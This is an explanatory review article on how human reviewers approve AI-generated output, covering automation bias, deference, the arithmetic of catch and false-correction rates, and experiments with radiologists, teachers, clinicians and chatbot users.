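# Reviewer competence and deference when humans approve AI-generated content

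## What a person does when approving AI output

In human review of AI output, a person examines what an AI system has produced, such as a diagnosis, letter, report or piece of code, before anyone uses it. This reviewer can accept, change or reject the output. A reviewer is also a named approver if the organisation records their name against the approval and can hold them answerable for it. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes an example from the New York courts, a model rule that the state's judges may adopt. Under this rule, anyone who signs a court filing written with AI, whether a lawyer or a person representing themselves, certifies that they have reviewed it carefully.

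The point of review is to prevent harm. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe, and warn that overseers can add errors and biases of their own. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise calls oversight "meaningful" only when it improves decisions. By that standard, the presence of a reviewer matters much less than how the reviewer treats correct and incorrect outputs.

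### Forms of review

In decision support, a system advises a person on a decision that the person formally makes. A radiologist may see the software's reading of a scan before forming a view, or only afterwards. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls these orders AI-first and human-first. In the experiments it summarises, people who saw the advice first were faster and more confident, while those who had to give a provisional answer first followed wrong advice less often. One comparison, however, found no difference in overall accuracy.

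Elsewhere the AI writes a complete draft and the reviewer edits it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed protocol for work that people share with AI agents, lets the reviewer approve a draft, reject it with a reason, override it with edits, abstain, or escalate it. The protocol stores the AI's draft separately from the person's final version and records whether the edit kept the AI's underlying decision. This record distinguishes, for example, adding a missing detail to an insurance coverage letter from reversing the coverage decision, which a count of edits alone would not do.

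Short, uniform items usually go into a queue, where the reviewer accepts or rejects each in turn. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used such a queue with 2,784 people recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct.

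The least demanding form of review is a sample check, in which a reviewer might read fifty letters out of every thousand and let the rest go out unread. The sample can show how often the AI makes mistakes, which may lead someone to fix or withdraw it, but any mistakes in the other 950 letters still reach the recipients.

A reviewer can do any of these thoroughly or as a formality. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in large language model applications, contrasts ceremonial review and formal sign-off with substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and reasoning behind an output. It warns that item-by-item review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or the output is fluent.

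### Names for the ways review fails

Two reviewers can approve the same output for different reasons. A reviewer defers when they adopt the AI's answer because the AI gave it, without testing it against their own evidence. For example, a doctor who signs after reading only the software's summary of a scan has deferred, even if the summary is right, but a doctor who reached a diagnosis from the scan before seeing that the software agreed has not.

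Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, as when a lawyer files a brief citing a case that the AI invented. Under-reliance is rejecting correct output, as when an editor strikes out a correct date because a machine supplied it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats reliance as behaviour and trust as a state of mind, with the two only loosely linked. For example, a person in a hurry can rely heavily on a tool they do not much trust.

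Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice and discount the evidence against it: a nurse gives the dose on the screen although the chart beside it lists a lower maximum. Automation complacency is a slackening of attention because the system has usually been right: an accountant who opened every invoice in January opens hardly any by June. Both can lead to a commission error, which is acting on wrong automated advice, such as shutting down a healthy engine after a false fire warning. They can also lead to an omission error, which is missing a problem because the automated system did not point it out, such as overlooking a fracture that the software left unmarked. (Legal writers sometimes use the same two words for faults in the draft itself. For Williams, an invented citation is an error of commission and a missing precedent is one of omission.)

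Reviewers also bring two kinds of knowledge to the job. Domain competence is knowing the subject well enough to tell a right output from a plausible wrong one. AI literacy is knowing how AI systems work and fail. When checking a legal argument, a reviewer with AI literacy knows that chatbots invent court cases and will look each one up, but also needs domain competence to see that a real case does not support the argument.

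### From control rooms to cockpits

These worries predate generative AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about chemical plants and similar processes, where engineers had automated routine control and left an operator to watch for faults. Her central irony was that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working well. If a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more variables, the person cannot retrace its decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

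She added that skills fade without use, so an expert who only watches may no longer be an expert when a fault occurs. Even highly motivated people stop paying close attention to a display after about half an hour if little happens on it. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

*Ironies of Automation* is an argument based on earlier studies, and it concerns continuous processes that keep running while the operator decides what to do. But a reviewer with a finished letter can usually stop and open the file it was based on. Checking can also take much less time than doing the work. Looking up whether a cited case exists, for example, takes a minute. Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly where the only real way to test the output is to redo the work.

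In a 1999 paper, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported a controlled test of whether automation biases decision-making. Skitka described the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew a simple simulator for eight sessions. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and they pressed a button when something required a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

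There were 100 events. On six of them the aid gave no prompt, and students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. On another six events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these six wrong instructions on average, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. (The second figure has no comparison group, since nobody can obey a wrong instruction without an aid to issue it.)

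The aid was right 94% of the time on each count, but the students guessed about 82%. They followed it despite underestimating its accuracy, so blind faith does not explain why they relied on it. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

The participants were students busy with other tasks, so the percentages do not apply to a consultant signing a report. But experience did not reliably prevent such errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes related trials in which nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire, and the pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to act on.

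However, the aided students did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for the students without the aid. A person using a machine can do better than a person alone and still let through a large share of the machine's mistakes. Finding out whether the person improves on the machine takes a separate calculation.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the AI's output is wrong with probability p. The reviewer's catch rate, q, is the share of those errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. The false correction rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. Two kinds of error are left after review: the AI's errors that the reviewer missed, p(1−q), and the new errors that the reviewer introduced, (1−p)f. So the error rate after review is

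p(1−q) + (1−p)f

Without review, the error rate would be p. Review lowers it only when pq, the share of outputs the reviewer repairs, is greater than (1−p)f, the share the reviewer spoils.

In the first of two invented cases, each with 1,000 outputs, p is 5%, q is 60% and f is 1%. The AI gets 50 outputs wrong, and the reviewer fixes 30 of them, leaving 20. The reviewer also spoils an average of 9.5 of the 950 correct outputs. That makes 29.5 errors in total, a rate of 2.95%, so review reduces errors by about two-fifths.

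In the second, the AI is better and the reviewer less alert, with p at 1%, q at 40% and f still at 1%. The AI gets 10 outputs wrong and the reviewer fixes 4, leaving 6. The reviewer also spoils 1% of the 990 correct outputs, or 9.9. That makes 15.9 errors, a rate of 1.59%, which is higher than the 1% without review.

Review breaks even when the AI's error rate is p = f/(q+f), which is about 2.4% for the reviewer in the second case. Below that rate, this reviewer does more harm than good, despite being no more careless than before.

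The 1999 experiment provides values for the formula. The aid was wrong on 12 of the 100 events, so p is 12%. From Skitka's averages, the students handled 5.64 of those 12 correctly, a catch rate of 47%. They also mishandled about 5 of the 88 events on which the aid was right, which makes f roughly 5.6%. This is a loose use of f, since many of these were probably correct prompts that a busy student failed to act on. The formula then gives an error rate of 11.3%, less than one percentage point better than the 12% for the aid alone.

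Review also costs time. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that includes the cost: review beats immediate acceptance only when the AI's error probability exceeds the error rate left after review plus c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L the loss from an error. With the formula above put in for the error rate after review, the condition becomes

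[pq − (1−p)f] × L > c

In the first invented case the bracket comes to 2.05%, so if an error costs £1,000, a review is worth up to £20.50 per output. In the second case the bracket is negative, so the review isn't worth paying for, whatever an error costs. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often are not. A reviewer who catches one lethal dose but introduces ten spelling mistakes has raised the error rate, yet the review was still worth paying for.

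A person's q and f also depend on what they are reviewing. Beck and colleagues planted several types of error in their greenhouse-gas figures. Participants caught 82% of the garbled numbers and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Only 21% of participants accepted one correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions. A single catch rate therefore hides large differences between types of error, and it will change whenever the mix of errors changes.

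The two rates also tend to move together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse the overseer's job as signal detection, the framework psychologists use for tasks such as spotting a faint blip on a radar screen. A more suspicious observer catches more real signals but also raises more false alarms. Catching more signals without raising more false alarms requires better information or better knowledge. In the study by Beck and colleagues, participants who disliked AI missed fewer wrong figures and rejected more correct ones. They were more accurate overall, but four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong. Where only one output in a hundred is wrong, the same suspicion could easily do more harm than good.

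### What an approval log leaves out

An organisation that wants to know whether its review works will probably start with its approval log, which records who accepted, changed or rejected each output and when. The log gives the share of outputs that reviewers changed. If every catch and every false correction counts as a change, this share is pq + (1−p)f, where p is the share of outputs that contain errors, q is the share of those outputs that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. All three are unknown, so the organisation cannot calculate q or f from this share alone.

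The first invented case produces about 40 changes per 1,000 outputs, and so does a third invented case, in which p is 1%, q is 40% and f is 3.6%. A manager could not tell the two cases apart from their logs, yet review cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.95% in the first and raises it from 1% to about 4.2% in the third.

Williams writes that in legal drafting, a high rate of acceptance at first reading may mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewer is lenient, and that a certificate shows only that a review took place, not that it worked. A high correction rate doesn't prove that the review worked either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading these rates alongside a qualitative review of individual cases.

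Time stamps are a limited guide to how accurately someone reviewed. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and they spent the same average time on figures they judged correctly as on those they misjudged. People who took longer over the whole task missed fewer errors after adjustment for other differences between them, but they also rejected more correct figures.

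To measure q and f, someone has to know the right answers independently of the reviewer. A second expert can re-examine a sample, which must include outputs the first reviewer approved. Or the organisation can use seeded errors, which are known mistakes put into the review queue to measure or motivate checking.

*EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI agents that rate videos of teaching, used planted errors in this way. Experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If every flag had led to a change that fixed a wrong output or spoiled a correct one, the review would have reduced errors only if the AI was wrong more than 18.5% of the time. Flagging an output was separate from revising a rating, though. Experts revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the AI's output was correct, so revisions alone would barely have distinguished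 wrong outputs from correct ones.

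## How reviewers combine the AI's answer with their own judgment

A reviewer who has looked at the evidence must combine their own view with the AI's answer to reach one judgment. Probability theory sets a standard for doing this well, and experiments can measure how far people fall short of it.

### The ideal

An ideal reviewer gives the AI's answer more weight the more reliable it is, and less the more it rests on evidence the reviewer has already counted. People easily forget this overlap in evidence, and it can change the decision.

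Suppose a radiologist is looking for a disease that one patient in ten has, so the odds before anyone looks at the scan are 1:9. The radiologist sees a faint shadow, which is three times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. The shadow multiplies the odds by 3, to 3:9, or a probability of 25%. Then the software flags the scan. It flags sick patients six times as often as healthy ones, so its flag, taken alone, multiplies the odds by 6.

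The shadow and the flag are independent if, among sick patients and also among healthy ones, the software is equally likely to flag a scan with or without a shadow. In that case, both multipliers apply in full, so the odds become 18:9 and the probability is 67%.

But the software may have flagged the scan because it detected the same shadow, plus something the radiologist missed. Its multiplier of 6 then already includes the radiologist's 3, so only a factor of 2 is new. The odds become 6:9, and the probability is 40%. If doctors treat this disease only when it is more likely than not, they would treat the patient if the software's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, but not if it overlaps in this way.

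Anyone could get the same 40% from the flag alone, without looking at the scan. If the software has already taken all of the radiologist's evidence into account, the radiologist adds nothing. To improve on the AI, a reviewer needs information it lacks, such as the patient's history or the knowledge that the flagged object is a wire lying on the patient's chest. In most real cases, the reviewer's evidence partly overlaps with the AI's, and a reviewer who sees only a score has little way of telling how much.

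### Radiologists with a better machine

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) compared professionals with this ideal. In its November 2025 revision, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible finding, they moved a slider to give its probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers scored the radiologists against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

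The AI, which saw only the image, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers calculated that the best possible combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' own estimates would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

The radiologists did not get that gain. Seeing the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they were no more accurate than without the predictions, and they took slightly longer. By contrast, the clinical history, which the AI did not have, cut their average error by 4%.

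The flat average concealed gains and losses. Seeing the prediction helped when the AI was nearly sure that a finding was absent, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Extra information cannot, on average, hurt someone who uses it correctly, so the radiologists must have been combining it wrongly. To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model to readings of the same patient by the same radiologist with and without the AI:

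log(final odds) = b × log(AI's multiplier) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence)

A perfect reviewer has b and d both equal to 1, and works out the AI's multiplier after allowing for what they have already seen. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.87. So the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated that evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

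Underweighting alone would not have made anyone worse off, because a radiologist who gives good evidence too little weight still judges better than one who ignores it. Counting evidence twice is more dangerous because it can make a person's judgment worse.

For example, suppose the shadow still multiplies the odds of disease by 3, but the software's prediction alone multiplies them by only 2. If the software has already taken the shadow into account, everything else it detected must lower the odds, multiplying them by two-thirds. The radiologist should therefore lower the estimate from 25% to 18%. A radiologist who treats the software's factor of 2 as new evidence instead raises the estimate to 40%. Giving that evidence a weight of only 0.26 reduces the error, but the estimate still rises to about 29%.

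Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how double counting should affect them. In 21.5% of readings, it should push the radiologist the wrong way, and the AI's help increased the average error by 0.043 (the overall average was 0.22). In 24.7%, it should push them the right way without overshooting, and the error fell by 0.111. In the remaining 53.8%, it should push them the right way but possibly too far, and the error rose by 0.033. Weighted by frequency, these effects add up to almost zero, which fits the finding of no average benefit.

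The researchers did not preregister this model, so it fits these readings well but is not a confirmed law. They also leave open whether the result applies to generative AI, which gives people text instead of a probability.

The researchers conclude that a case should usually go either to the AI or to a radiologist, and seldom to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. The AI did better alone than with a radiologist when it gave a finding a very low probability, but radiologists did better without the AI when its prediction was uncertain. The researchers calculated that dividing up the cases this way could save about half of the $10 cost of a radiologist's reading while reducing the harm from mistakes. If missing a finding is very harmful, radiologists would still handle about half of the cases, most of them without AI. The experiment did not test this scheme. The best division would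 also change if radiologists learned to combine the AI's prediction with their own evidence properly, because it would then be best to show them the prediction in most cases where a mistake would do serious harm.

In an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers on the radiology experiment, and the physician Eric Topol argued for clearly separate roles for AI and radiologists. But if the AI alone handles the cases where its confidence is high, nobody approves those outputs, so an organisation that has promised human approval of every output cannot divide the work this way.

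Another remedy is to keep the human reviewer but change the AI. In a discussion summarised in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring pointed out that a slightly weaker AI can make for a stronger team if it draws on information the person does not have. In the odds example, an independent flag that multiplies the odds by only 4 takes the radiologist from 25% to 57%, while the overlapping flag that multiplies them by 6 should take the radiologist only to 40%. The weaker software gives this radiologist more new information, and the radiologist would be right to treat it as independent.

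### A wrong mark that anyone could see

Reading an X-ray is hard, and the radiologists would have made some of their errors whatever was on the screen. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used a task that was almost trivial to check. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a piece of student work in the teacher's own subject, marked 5 out of 10, beside a list labelling each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. The list showed either four correct answers, which made the 5 too harsh (the fair mark was 8), or one, which made it too lenient (the fair mark was 2). The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a human colleague or an AI grading system, then asked the teachers for their own mark.

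Teachers did not need to know chemistry or grammar to see the error, because the list already showed which answers were correct. They only had to count those answers and double the number.

When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points away from the fair one if the harsh mark was said to come from a colleague, and 1.59 points away if it was said to come from an AI. The gap was therefore about 14% larger under the AI label, or 22% larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too lenient, the gap was 1.93 points under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, although a test that pooled both groups showed that the AI label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

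The gap was large even without AI. The proposed mark was three points out, and teachers who thought a colleague had given it left an error nearly half that size. Seeing a proposed mark influences people, whoever gave it. Some teachers may also have disagreed with the simple scheme, for example by giving credit for effort, and several commented that a fair mark depends on a pupil's circumstances. Neither the influence of a proposed mark nor disagreement with the scheme explains why the gap was larger under the AI label, because the work and the list were identical.

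So a reviewer may have all the information needed to correct an error and still correct only part of it. Reviewers can also catch errors in one direction more often than errors in the other. If teachers reviewed an AI's marks as they did here, they would leave its unduly harsh marks in place more often than a colleague's.

The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or called themselves good with technology. It was small and not statistically significant in each comparison group. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology are more sceptical reviewers.

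It is less clear why the teachers deferred. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. But they also report that teachers rated the supposed colleague as more able than the AI, whether the mark was harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, so they may partly have been justifying their own marks.

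### Taking the answer instead of working it out

The radiologists and teachers could draw on their own professional judgment. Other experiments gave members of the public problems that many of them could not easily solve.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for what is essentially deference. Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

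In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory. A third worked without AI, and the rest could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. The last two figures include the puzzles on which people did not consult the chatbot, nearly half of the total.

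People who consulted the chatbot accepted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they had only a limited ability to tell them apart. The 79.8% overstates deference, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of deference, because it compares people with and without the chatbot. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

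A later experiment with 450 people tested whether reviewers do better when they have a reason to check. Some received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, against 20.0% among people without the money or the feedback. They also rejected fewer of its correct answers, 7.8% against 12.4%. Greater suspicion alone would have led them to reject more of both, so their judgment of which answers were correct had improved.

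By the break-even formula for review, f/(q+f), reviewers without money and feedback would improve on an AI only if it was wrong more than 38% of the time. With money and feedback, the threshold falls to 16%. Both figures overstate how useful the reviewers were, since someone who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one. Even with money and feedback, reviewers got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to do without it. Shaw and Nave always gave the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

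A reviewer who cannot judge an output can also admit it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that people rarely write about so that the chatbot would get them wrong, which it nearly always did. Participants could always decline to answer.

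In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not anyone asked for it, as it does at the top of many search results, and the rates were 35% and 1%.

When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. The AI group attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have missed questions they would have answered correctly without AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average rating was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

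Marcoccia and colleagues also tried paying participants 10 cents for a correct answer and taking away 10 cents for a wrong one, while declining neither earned nor lost anything. In the experiment that reminded participants of these payments before every question, the rate of declining rose from 32% to 41% without AI and from 2% to 8% with it. Those who could use AI then got 16% right and about 76% wrong, which works out to an average loss of 6 cents a question. Those without AI lost about half a cent a question, whereas declining every question would have lost them nothing.

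The researchers argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who has found chatbots good at trivia has a decent reason to trust one on a question about a turtle, and nobody has yet tested whether an AI that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much. The experiments do show that people did not notice they had no grounds of their own for the answer. That matters for approval systems with an option to abstain or escalate, such as the CHAP protocol, because reviewers will use that option only if they realise they cannot judge.

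Confidence also rose in a more ordinary task. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip, and randomly assigned 300 of them to receive AI advice or not. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. The researchers had removed a key step from each AI plan. People who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but did not check it thoroughly and missed important information.

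These results seem to contradict the finding that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. One likely reason is that radiologists have their own reading to compare with the AI's answer, whereas someone with no idea what colour the turtle was does not. The form of the advice may matter too. The radiologists saw a probability and had to decide what to do with it, but anyone can copy a finished answer. None of these experiments varied either factor on its own, so this account is plausible but unconfirmed. Whatever the explanation, it would be a mistake to design a review process as if people always trust AI too much, or always too little.

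### Whether the pair beats its better half

Meta-analyses pool the results of many studies, so they give a better idea of what usually happens when people work with AI than individual experiments do, which can be chosen to support almost any view.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23. Standard deviations put scores from different tasks on a common scale. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to a reviewer's situation.

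The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks that Cabrera and colleagues ran in the same format, two of which make the contrast plain:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
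|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

People who are good at a task also seem to be good at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who are barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews cannot tell which of the AI's verdicts to overrule, so their changes lower accuracy overall. This quantifies Bainbridge's irony, because a reviewer is most likely to lower average accuracy on tasks that people do poorly, which are also the tasks where an organisation has the best reason to use an AI.

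The results also depended on the type of task. Human-AI combinations did worse by 0.27 when people chose between fixed options. They did better by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image, but that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Most of those experiments were done before generative AI became widespread. The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis of generative systems only, which updates automatically as new studies appear. Its October 2026 results (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Although the AI was much more capable, the pattern was the same: people with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone.

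The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most studies never measured the AI alone. It may also be somewhat too pessimistic, because it compares the combination with either the human or the AI, whichever scored higher in that experiment. Choosing the higher score favours whichever of them was lucky, and the combination gets no such advantage. The results also varied enormously between studies, so the average cannot predict how a particular hospital or law firm will fare. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

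Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, which is consistent with the advice from the radiology experiment to divide the cases. But the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so future experiments need to test whether the division caused the better results.

Findings also differ on whether explanations help. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons made no significant difference. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the papers behind the 2024 results, offers a possible explanation. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions had turned out to be right. Explanations went with combinations that beat both the person and the AI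 when participants got this feedback, and with combinations that fell short of the better of the two when they didn't. The reanalysis compares different studies, and its authors call for direct experiments. The reasoning is that people can learn when to believe an AI's explanations only by finding out which of its answers were wrong, which a reviewer can't do after approving a letter and never hearing of it again.

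## What clinical experiments show when the advice is wrong

In most clinical experiments on wrong advice, researchers take cases with known diagnoses and attach advice to each, some of it deliberately wrong. Clinicians then judge the cases without knowing which advice is wrong.

The harm measured in such an experiment depends on what wrong advice is compared with. Suppose doctors diagnose a certain case correctly 60% of the time on their own, 80% of the time with correct advice and 40% of the time with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points. But if every doctor in the study receives advice, the study doesn't measure the 60% baseline. It finds only the 40-point gap between correct and wrong advice, and half of that gap is the improvement from correct advice.

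Scoring can also inflate the measured harm. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with trainee breast radiologists, counted any response that matched the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, including mistakes the trainees would have made alone.

### Mammograms and a simulated AI

The usual reference point is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category presented as an AI's suggestion, though the researchers had simulated the AI. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

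| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy with correct advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that radiologists with different levels of experience were almost equally accurate when the AI's advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who had over 15 years of experience on average, did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong. Thomas Dratsch called it surprising that the system had affected even them.

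The simulated AI was right on 28 of the 40 test mammograms (70%) and wrong on 12. Weighting the accuracies in the table by those counts gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. Only the last group, the five most senior radiologists, did as well as someone who copied every suggestion would have.

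It is harder to tell how much the wrong advice lowered accuracy, because nobody read the mammograms without advice. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to read than the other 28. Even without AI, the very experienced radiologists would probably have read those 12 more accurately than their less experienced colleagues, so their 45.5% accuracy may reflect skill at reading mammograms as much as resistance to bad advice.

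AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment, published in July 2026, by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark. The readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone and 39% with the tool.

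These are omission errors. On the unmarked cancers, readers fixed their gaze slightly less often with the AI than without it (0.44 times a second against 0.47) and for slightly less time. This is consistent with people looking less carefully at an image the software has left unmarked, although such small changes seem unlikely to explain so large a fall by themselves.

False alarms had the opposite effect. In 14 cases where the tool had marked something harmless, the readers' specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. In one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so with the AI. The AI had displayed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured the readers, in which case an output that counts as an error can still contain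 useful information.

The Nottingham study was a pilot with ten readers, all of whom used the AI in the second round. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. But the study's main result removes one objection to the 2023 experiment, because the AI errors in Nottingham came from a product on the market.

### Training and feedback

One obvious remedy is to teach doctors how these systems fail. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other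 half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians then scored each diagnosis and the reasoning behind it, without knowing which group a participant belonged to. Participants averaged 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Because the errors affected half of the patients, the loss on those patients was probably about twice as large. The doctors were free to ignore the model, but about 70% in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

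So 20 hours of training do not make doctors immune. Whether the training helped at all remains unknown, because every participant had taken the course. And because everyone had access to the model, the trial cannot show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. (Researchers have since tested a warning cue on doctors with AI training.)

Feedback alone doesn't stop clinicians from accepting wrong advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 68 health professionals, 59 of them nurses, 21 short cases. Each case came with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation, which were deliberately wrong in 11 cases. After every decision, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations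 and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. On average they reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, but that lower trust often did not lead them to reject the advice.

Participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not verify their qualifications. The researchers also did not set out to test whether the nurses could diagnose these patients on their own, so some nurses may have had little basis for rejecting the advice. Fifty missing decisions were counted as rejections, so the acceptance rate among actual decisions was probably a little higher.

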